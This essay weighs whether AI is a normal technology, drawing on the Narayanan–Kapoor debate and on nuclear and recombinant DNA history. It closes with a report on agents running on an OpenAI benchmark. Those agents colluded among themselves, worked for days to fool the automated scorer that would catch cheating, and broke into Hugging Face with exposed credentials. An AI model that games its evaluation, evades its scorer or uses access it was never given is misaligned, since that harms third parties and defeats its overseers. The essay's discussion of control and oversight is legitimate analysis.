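In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that the right comparison is between AI on its own and people who use AI. Computers are far ahead in chess, and a human partner adds almost nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't count experiments in which people give up a small bonus to charity as evidence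 of such persuasion, because people often give to charity anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the fear of superintelligence as a chain in which AI becomes more capable, capability brings power, and power leads to a loss of human control. People who hold this fear tend to think that nobody can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they want to ensure it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but want to stop capability from turning into power. They would give each system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, build in automatic cut-offs and make its actions reversible. Orangutans could not restrict what humans had access to, so if these controls work, the analogy fails even for extremely capable AI.

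Controls on AI work only if people keep using them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI finish large jobs without supervision. They expect the market to discourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. But this gives companies less reason to supervise a system that almost never fails.

### Resilience as a policy

Their policy for catastrophic risks is resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it without knowing exactly what will go wrong. Most of their measures would be useful whichever side is right about AI: research on risks, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting, early warning systems and stronger defences against hackers. They also want more competition and more open models, so that defenders have good AI and no single company becomes a point of failure.

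They oppose nonproliferation, which means attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They think such rules concentrate power and become unenforceable as training gets cheaper. They concede that open models could make a superintelligence harder to control if one ever appeared, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a decision to allow open models would be hard to reverse.

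### The AI Futures Project's six objections

Two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came out, the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written mostly by the blogger Scott Alexander, answers six claims it attributes to the essay.

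**Slow diffusion.** Alexander and his colleagues think that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving the hospital. People can use AI much as they would consult a junior colleague, so it needs little installation. They also think that the only adopters who matter for their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor answered with a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Many others who "used AI" had it transcribe their notes. This is a good reply about doctors, but it doesn't address AI companies, which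 can use a new model on the day they finish it.

Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so twenty years can't be the minimum time needed to learn. Alexander and his colleagues attribute the difference to how much a learner gets from each hour of experience, and see no reason AI can't improve at this. One of their readers objected that teenagers start with balance, vision and reflexes that took evolution millions of years to produce. But engineers could train a general model first and then teach it to drive.

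Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence a confused idea. Their critics cite a joke paper that uses the usual arguments for this view to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has many dimensions too, and it is unclear whether a long thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The critics also see no reason why the best human forecasters should be at the limit of what is possible, since trained amateurs and then teams with better statistics have since overtaken the best of 1985. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this was their own point, because better tools made the human forecasters better and AI is another tool.

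Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The strongest objection from Alexander and his colleagues is to this claim. They agree that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is near human level, but they compare using such measures against something much more capable to choosing a good password when a national intelligence service wants you dead. Spy agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about their own staff's loyalty.

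Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it was zero all along, as happened with the asteroid YR4. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, and they think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too poorly grounded to guide policy. Alexander and his colleagues reply that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. They argue that being unsure whether something is dangerous doesn't justify acting as if it were safe, and recall early March 2020, when some commentators considered a coronavirus pandemic too uncertain to act on.

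Narayanan and Kapoor decline to plan for what comes after the world they describe, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have prepared for computers. Their critics answer that people have often wished an earlier generation had started work sooner on problems such as antibiotic resistance. The critics also say that a danger fifty years away would fall on our children.

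Narayanan and Kapoor did not answer Alexander point by point, because they thought he had misunderstood where they disagreed. His case centres on recursive self-improvement. They think it would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to powerful AI are mostly outside the system and a better design can't remove them. In a footnote, though, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens.

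### Common ground

Despite their differences, both sides want transparency rules, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation, and the AI Futures Project counts Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Narayanan, Kapoor and others published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI should not make important decisions or run critical systems, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to speed up its own AI research.

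They also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it can do everything people can do, and that such AI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use in the near future. This considerably narrows the dispute over whether AI differs in kind. Both sides can accept that present AI belongs with electricity and that a future AI might not. They disagree about whether such a system is coming soon and whether people would give it much control.

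### The position in 2026

Narayanan gave the fullest recent version of this view in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul on 9 July 2026. According to the transcript, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he thinks the framework holds "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement makes AI's future effects unlike those of the past. In 2025 he and Kapoor had called the field "nowhere close" to that point. He now says a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab, though he thinks the term covers everything from automated tuning, which is decades old, to replacing hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. Two months before the keynote, in his abstract for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (2026), he took seriously the possibility that AI will automate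 most cognitive labour.

He also reported new measurements of reliability. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might succeed every time on 70 per cent of tasks, and a company could use it for those. But it might instead fail without warning three times in ten on any task, so the company couldn't use it unsupervised for anything important. His team tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

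His answer to superintelligence is now openly political. He thinks that if AI systems ever own companies and hire and fire people, human dignity and democracy will already have suffered a catastrophe, even if the systems are perfectly aligned. He wants people to refuse to allow this. That is reasonable, but it makes human control depend on an unfinished political struggle, which is less reassuring than the history of electricity.

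Hendrix (2026) reports in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents on 16 July, a week after the keynote. Narayanan and Kapoor keep a list of their most important essays. In the newest, from August, they argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. No title on the list mentions the break-in, although it bears directly on their claim that control is not especially hard.

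### Firms, users and code

The two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading, partly because they measure different things. A survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But the survey also implied that AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only minutes a week on Amazon and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

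The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to roughly 10 per cent two years later. The bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the share rose to about 18 per cent. Most of that increase came from the change in the question, so the two series are not directly comparable. A rise of about three percentage points a year fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than their critics'. However, electric motors took a decade to go from about 5 to 25 per cent of factory power, so AI adoption is not slow by the standard they chose. The survey also counts a firm as a user whether one employee tries AI or everyone depends on it.

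ChatGPT's growth is evidence against the view that AI is normal technology. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed this as curiosity, and said that growth had slowed sharply once the early adopters ran out, with only about 200 million users a year later. Growth later picked up, with OpenAI reporting 200 million weekly users in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025.

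The view that AI is normal technology has stronger support when it comes to user behaviour. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day. Use then rose a great deal when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This increase did not take years because the company changed the product instead of waiting for users to change their habits.

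Software should be the easiest field for AI to spread through quickly, since programmers like new tools and can install them in minutes. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams using AI heavily merged 98 per cent more code changes but completed only 21 per cent more tasks. Reviewing each change took 91 per cent longer, and Faros found no clear improvement at company level. In a randomised trial by METR the same year, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current agents, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason for caution about surveys that ask people how much faster AI makes them.

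Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, relays the economist Christian Catalini's explanation that AI has made it much cheaper to generate things but not to verify them. This fits Narayanan's estimate that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. Even if AI made writing and debugging instant, engineers would work only 1.5 times as fast.

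These findings all support Narayanan and Kapoor on the gap between activity and output. They are weaker evidence for a delay of decades, because people also check each other's work less as they come to trust it, and a more reliable AI could take over some of the checking. The data also come from AI that works alongside people, so they don't show how quickly things would change once AI no longer needed people.

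### Leontief's horses

The history of electricity is reassuring about jobs because machines have always left people other work to do. Engines replaced muscle and calculators replaced arithmetic, but they made it more valuable to know how to operate an engine or which sums to do. Workers whose skills lost their value could usually learn new ones, or at least their children could. The economic argument that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies is that it might replace the ability to learn new work, which people have always fallen back on.

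In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued that human labour would lose its central place in production, just as horses had lost theirs in farming when tractors first reduced their role and then ended it.

For a long time, new technology increased the demand for horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), report that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways spread. Trains replaced horses on long journeys but created much short-distance haulage to and from stations. An economist in 1900 could have pointed to sixty years of evidence that engines create work for horses. The number on farms peaked at over 26 million around 1918, but by 1960, after the spread of tractors and lorries, about 3 million were left.

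Economists' main reply is that horses could do little except pull and carry, while people take up new kinds of work. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. Demand can also grow when a task gets cheaper. Narayanan notes that cash machines made it affordable for banks to open more branches, which then hired more tellers. He also notes that the number of radiologists grew in the decade after Hinton predicted that they would nearly disappear within five years.

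The examples of bank tellers and translators are weaker than they look. Tellers have been losing jobs since customers began banking on their phones, so cash machines may have been to tellers what railways were to horses. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in July 2026 Narayanan used them as an example of stable employment. Both could be true if freelancers lost work and salaried translators kept it, but translators are not a clear case for either side.

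A more general reply uses comparative advantage. Even if AI were better than people at everything, there would be only so many computers, and their owners would use them where they earn most. People could still do the rest. This is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage. For a task that AI can do equally well, an employer will pay a person no more per hour than:

highest wage = (human's output per hour ÷ AI's output per hour) × cost of running the AI for an hour

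Suppose a person checks 2 invoices an hour and an AI checks 10. If the AI costs $50 an hour to run because computers are in high demand, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If computing becomes plentiful and the cost falls to $5, the limit falls to $1. The economic historian Gregory Clark wrote in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have covered the horse's feed.

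Brynjolfsson and McAfee think people have a better defence than any of these because, unlike horses, they can own property and vote. People who could no longer earn a living could live on what AI produced if they owned some of it or voted to tax it. Many would probably also prefer a human nurse or teacher at any price they could afford.

The argument about horses is also very different from the orangutan analogy, because tractors had no desires of their own. The horses' owners decided to stop breeding animals that cost more than they earned, and the owners remained in charge throughout. If AI did to workers what tractors did to horses, the immediate danger would come from the people who owned the AI.

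### Machines that invent

Invention is the other human ability that earlier machines did not replace. Microscopes and computers helped researchers, but every laboratory still needed people to decide what was worth looking for. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war, wrote in 1965 that the first machine much cleverer than any human would be the last invention people needed to make, because it could design its own successors. He added that this would be true only if the machine was docile enough to tell us how to control it.

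Economists who study growth have a simple way to express why this could be a break with the past. Let A be the stock of useful ideas and R the amount of research effort:

growth rate of ideas = R ÷ A^β

When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as they accumulate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found this in several fields. For example, by the time of their study, maintaining the steady doubling of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Human societies have sustained growth by adding researchers, which can't continue forever because the number of people is limited.

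If AI does the research, R depends on the number of computers and how well they run, and new ideas can improve both. If R is proportional to A^γ, the growth rate is proportional to A^(γ−β). Growth then speeds up when γ is larger than β, because each round of ideas makes the next come faster, and slows down when γ is smaller, even if AI does all the research. Electricity raised output for decades but could not start this loop on its own, because people still had to do the research.

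Automated invention would therefore be a difference in kind, but a runaway would also require γ to be the larger number. The equation also includes only research effort. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that the essential steps that are hardest to speed up can limit growth, however fast the others become. Their argument extends Pinker's point about slow experiments to the whole economy.

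Narayanan also doubts that AI is close to inventing in the full sense. AI does best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody has a good test for a promising new idea. His team is trying to build one. They give agents a few thousand dollars and a research question that human researchers have already answered but not yet published, so the agents can't look up the solution and the researchers can judge the attempt. Their August essay, based on two case studies, reports that the agents were not yet capable of this work.

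## Nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA: earlier technologies treated as exceptional

AI is not the first technology that experts have considered too different from others to handle in the usual way. In 1946 the United States proposed something close to international ownership of atomic energy facilities, which nobody had proposed for power stations in response to electricity. In 1974 biologists halted some of their own experiments because they feared creating new diseases.

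### A plan to own the world's uranium

The physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race in the summer of 1944, a year before the first test. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the proposals that followed. The most detailed was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Its central assumption was that inspection alone could never prevent countries from building bombs. The report instead proposed that a United Nations agency own all the raw material, run every dangerous plant and license the harmless uses. The agency would also spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would start far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Nobody made comparable proposals for any other weapon in the 1940s.

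President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, which Baruch changed before taking it to the United Nations in June 1946. He left mining to private companies. He demanded that violators be punished swiftly, with no veto in the Security Council, and that a survey of Soviet resources come first. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days with a plan to ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, leaving each country to punish its own offenders. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

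The main difficulty was who would go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its resources while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, secrecy about their research and secrecy about their uranium, and that the plan asked them to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, since the United States would have disarmed at the start. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb.

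Stalin wanted his own bomb in any case, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. One war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved international control, though they warn that this is a single case.

Neither side paused its programme during the talks. The number of bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, and by 1964 Britain, France and China had tested their own. People can agree that a technology is exceptional and still disagree completely about what to do. Because the bomb was so dangerous, several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had one, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war.

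### What the later treaties achieved

Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) lists the next major attempts at control as President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that grew out of it, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let IAEA inspectors check their civilian plants. In return, they get access to nuclear energy and a promise that the countries that have nuclear weapons will work towards disarmament. A history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, which enriched uranium for the first bombs, notes that the IAEA relies on inspection, a method the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report had rejected.

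In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. Of those, Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. Agreements between Washington and Moscow also helped reduce the world's stockpile from around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Treaties were not the only reason for restraint, because bombs are expensive and many countries had American protection. Luck helped as well, as in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly guessed that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm.

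Two features of the technology made this partial success easier. Making bomb material takes large plants, which inspectors have some chance of finding. Also, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, extra warheads bring little advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, so the superpowers could give some up with little loss. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would stop being useful to a government.

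### Seven months without certain experiments

By the early 1970s biologists could make recombinant DNA by joining a gene from one organism to a small ring of bacterial DNA. They could then put the result into a bacterium, which copied the gene every time it divided. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes scientists' worry that genes for cancer or drug resistance could cross between species this way and escape from the laboratory. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to put off the experiments that worried it most. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

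The following February, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the terms.

Each experiment would have one of four levels of containment, depending on its estimated risk. At the lowest level, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat, drink or smoke while working. At the highest, they would work behind air locks and shower on the way out. Riskier experiments would also require weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. Scientists would still put off a few kinds of work, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or growing more than ten litres of bacteria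 that could make harmful products. The rules would start strict and change with the evidence, and Berg and colleagues suggested annual meetings to review them.

They admitted that they knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they feared. They seem to have been right about the hazards. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 for the research it funded, and began to relax them within a few years. Bacteria with a human gene have made insulin for diabetics since the 1980s, and nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of work.

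The good outcome could mean that the precautions worked or that there was never much danger. The second explanation probably matters more, because the feared harms still did not appear when laboratories ran far more experiments under looser rules. But the Asilomar terms covered only accidents. They did not address the danger of someone deliberately making a harmful organism, which remains.

### When to stop and when to start again

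Aaronson asked the people who wanted an AI pause whether their reasons would have applied to almost any new technology. In 1974, before recombinant DNA technology had hurt anybody, biologists called for a pause on some experiments because an escaped bacterium could keep multiplying without anyone's help. That reason did not apply to the printing press, so it is possible to support one pause without supporting a pause on every new technology.

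He also asked how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. The biologists resumed without knowing this, once they could rank experiments by risk, contain the risky ones and revise the rules later. Aaronson describes the Orthodox as setting a much higher standard for AI, requiring a mathematical explanation of why a system will do nothing bad.

The builders of the atomic bomb came closer to that standard on one question, whether the first test might set fire to the atmosphere. According to the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million, and the physicist Edward Teller later ruled it out entirely. The physicists could assess this risk because they understood the relevant reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory that predicts what a trained AI system will do.

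The Asilomar approach would be easier to copy, but AI makes each part of it harder. Biologists could sort experiments by the organism the DNA came from, but a general AI system is harder to classify because the same system can write a letter or attack a network. A weakened bacterium might mutate, but it could not recognize that it was being tested, as an AI system might. The pause also required little sacrifice because recombinant DNA had no practical uses yet. AI companies already have customers and rivals, so they have much more to lose by stopping.

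### Joy's argument from self-replication

Joy discussed the bomb because he thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous. All three could produce things that copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one robot can become many. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas he expected that people would need only knowledge to misuse the newer technologies. A small group or a single accident could then do damage on a scale that had previously required a government.

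Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research. As evidence that they could, he cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. This evidence is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The treaty gave no inspectors the power to uncover it. Joy did expect verification to be difficult, especially for technologies with large commercial markets.

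Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought molecular assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost anything, including more of themselves, would quite likely be feasible within twenty years. Nobody has built one. Engineered organisms did become common, and he reported that by 2000 more than half of the world's soybeans carried genes from other species. But farmers planted those soybeans, which did not take over the countryside by themselves. To cause a catastrophe, a technology that can reproduce must also make copies that survive and spread faster than people can remove them.

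Joy was less worried about self-replication in computer networks, which he thought could at worst disable a machine or bring down a network. That was reasonable for the computer viruses of the time, but it is a poor guide to software that can also break into other computers, earn money and persuade people to help it.

A replicator can be dangerous without being intelligent. In the nanotechnology disaster Joy describes, mindless machines destroy the living world. His argument therefore supports the claim that several technologies differ in kind from earlier ones, without relying on the orangutan analogy.

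### Five features compared

The comparison with AI depends on which features made the earlier technologies easier or harder to control:

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without a user | No | Organisms grow and spread unaided, but do not plan | Agents choose their own steps after someone starts them |
| Copies itself | No | Yes, where the organism can survive | Software is easy to copy, but each running copy needs a computer |
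| Helps design its successor | No | Only as a research tool | Increasingly, under human direction |
| Needs scarce materials | Yes | No | Yes to train the best models, much less to run a published one |
| Allows recovery from a first failure | Yes after one accident, perhaps not after a large war | Yes after most leaks, perhaps not after a severe pandemic | Yes so far, but not if the system can prevent correction |

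Engineered bacteria were copying themselves fifty years ago, so AI is not the first technology to do so. Its ability to act without a user is more unusual. A bacterium grows wherever conditions allow, while an AI agent can try another route when something blocks it, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. AI also plays a part in designing its successors, which has no real precedent in nuclear weapons or engineered bacteria because neither can do research.

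Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Training a leading model takes a great many of them, in data centres that are hard to hide. But once someone publishes a model, anyone with suitable hardware can copy it, which isn't possible with enriched uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that governments could control nuclear materials without disrupting much industry. Chips have many more uses, so controlling them could disrupt more.

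Recovery is the most important row in the table, and the other features matter mainly because they affect it. An AI that spread to many computers, resisted removal and helped to build a better version of itself would be much harder to correct than one that did only one of these things. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even an obscure company could cause a catastrophe if its agent escaped and copied itself. They consider this misalignment risk speculative, so they and the people who fear such an agent disagree about whether it will exist.

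### Whether "AI is different" can answer everything

People can use a list of differences as an excuse to ignore history. *But AI is Different*, an unsigned guest post on a Substack newsletter, complains that people who fear AI dismiss every precedent in this way. When someone points out that rulers have controlled rebellious populations for thousands of years, they reply that superintelligence will be more capable and more alien. When someone points out that a shortage of computing power limits AI research, they reply that a clever enough system will find a way around it. Because nobody has specified the future system in detail, they can claim it differs from any precedent in whatever way they need, and no observation of present AI can count against the claim.

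The post adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even though they have archives to study. It concludes that predictions about an unprecedented machine, based on reasoning alone, should be even less reliable.

A commenter that introduces itself as an autonomous AI agent called Luci replies that this applies equally to anyone confident that AI resembles the past. Luci argues that putting an unprecedented system into a reference class is as hard to justify as leaving it out. It thinks the result should be wide uncertainty, which is a reason for caution when the stakes are high. Another commenter accepts past technologies as a guide to how quickly AI will spread, but not to whether it will automate all intellectual work, because AI has a much clearer way to do that than television ever had.

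The complaint is fair when someone invents a new difference after each objection, but weaker when someone names a difference in advance and explains how it would stop people from correcting harms. Biologists did the latter in 1974 for bacteria carrying recombinant DNA, and experience later showed that they had overestimated the danger. Their error is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it also shows that claims that a technology is different can be tested against evidence.

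### Two per cent or twenty-five

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the choice of reference class. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that something will happen on the next trial, for a person who began with no idea how likely it was. If it has happened s times in n trials:

chance next time = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Suppose someone counts 50 major technologies, none of which caused human extinction. The rule gives a probability of 1 ÷ 52, or about 2 per cent, that the next one will. Someone else thinks that only nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA are exceptional enough to compare with AI. Neither has caused extinction, so the rule gives 1 ÷ 4, or 25 per cent. They agree on every historical fact, but the second figure is 13 times the first.

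Neither figure is an estimate of the danger from AI. The choice of 50 technologies is arbitrary, and a list of 500 would give 0.2 per cent. The rule also assumes, falsely, that every technology in a class is equally risky and independent of the others. Putting AI in a class of its own would give 50 per cent, but only because the rule starts there with no data. The calculation is also about extinction, while the orangutan analogy is about losing control, which people could survive, as orangutans have so far.

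Neither list could include a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to count it. Survivors will see a record without extinction whether the past risks were tiny or large, so that record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Near misses and smaller disasters are more informative, because people live to record them. For example, we learn more about the risk of nuclear war from Petrov's false alarm than from the fact that humanity still exists.

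### What would count as evidence

The claim that AI differs in kind can be tested only if its defenders say which feature sets AI apart and what they expect to observe because of it. The most useful evidence would show whether people can keep correcting AI's failures. Companies could record each serious failure of an AI agent, how long people took to notice it, and whether the remedy still worked in the next model. If remedies keep working as models become more capable, AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. If failures become harder to find, or new models learn to get around old remedies, people are losing the ability to correct failures that made those earlier technologies tolerable.

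Researchers can also test copying directly. In a sealed network, they could tell an agent to keep itself running and see whether it can obtain computing power, copy itself and survive a determined attempt to remove it. To test whether AI can design its successors, they could check whether AI progress keeps speeding up without a matching increase in chips or human researchers, an effect that neither nuclear weapons nor engineered bacteria ever produced.

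Evidence could also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. They made their predictions about forecasting and persuasion partly so that people could check this view. If either prediction failed, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up one of their reasons for thinking that people can stay in control.

Nobody can safely run the final test, which would be to build a superintelligence and see who ends up in charge. Tests on weaker systems can only show a trend, and someone who expects more capable systems to resist correction can always explain away a reassuring result. To avoid that, they would need to say beforehand how capable a system must be before they expect it to resist, and to change their minds if people built such a system and it did not.

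## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: whether software that acts is still a tool

The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI is different from a bomb or a bacterium because it makes decisions. A bomb does nothing until someone sets it off, and a bacterium grows without choosing anything. In a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble about his book *Nexus*, he calls AI an agent and not a tool because it can write a commentary on the Bible, while Gutenberg's press could only copy the text. He told Korean Air's magazine, Morning Calm (2025), that everything people had made before, from Stone Age implements to the atomic bomb, was a tool entirely under their control. In his 2026 session at Davos, recorded in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he compared AI to a knife that could choose between slicing salad and killing someone.

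If Harari is right, the answer to Aaronson's question about the printing press is that arguing with a pamphlet's author or jailing him would not help against a press that decided for itself what to print.

In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute calls Harari's view "erroneous but increasingly dominant" and maintains that AI is a tool. Harari's history is certainly oversimplified. People had lost control of tools long before AI, since a landmine can kill someone decades after the army that laid it has gone home. Simple machines also make decisions of a sort, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating. But the thermostat's designer chose both of its options in advance, while an AI agent can pick a method that nobody listed, or even one that its makers have forbidden. This difference is narrower than the one Harari claims and easier to check against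 events.

### Programs that nobody wrote line by line

AI developers also understand their products less well than most programmers understand theirs. When an ordinary program goes wrong, a programmer can look for the faulty line of code and change it. A trained AI model consists of billions of numbers and has no such line, so engineers generally have to test it in a new situation to find out what it will do there.

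Many useful things are opaque in this way. Doctors have given lithium to people with bipolar disorder for decades without fully understanding why it works. They can rely on trials without a full theory because lithium acts the same whether or not it is being tested. An AI model that can recognise a test might behave differently during one. But many current models write out their reasoning before they act, so people can often read what a model was trying to do.

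### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The agents were told that they would fail if they used any other method. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from each other. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability.

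Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake, since the flaw gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's designers put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

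(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI invited three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to study what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at the company, where they examined the records of about 1,300 agents. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

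### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

On 8 July an agent that had judged its task impossible left a note asking for help on an internal service meant for installing software. Other agents found the note and answered. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files without being told to. They assigned each other jobs, set up mailboxes and let each other veto risky steps, though not always competently. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan, got no reply and went ahead.

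Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags and passed, because OpenAI wasn't checking how they got them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would go through their records and disqualify cheats, so they spent days trying to fool it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, agents gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, a small share of those OpenAI had launched. The small share is weak evidence of restraint, because few agents had found the message board. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent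 joined in.

### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify why agents joined, using a sample of 100 that joined during the busiest period. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The main reason was learning about the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification carefully.

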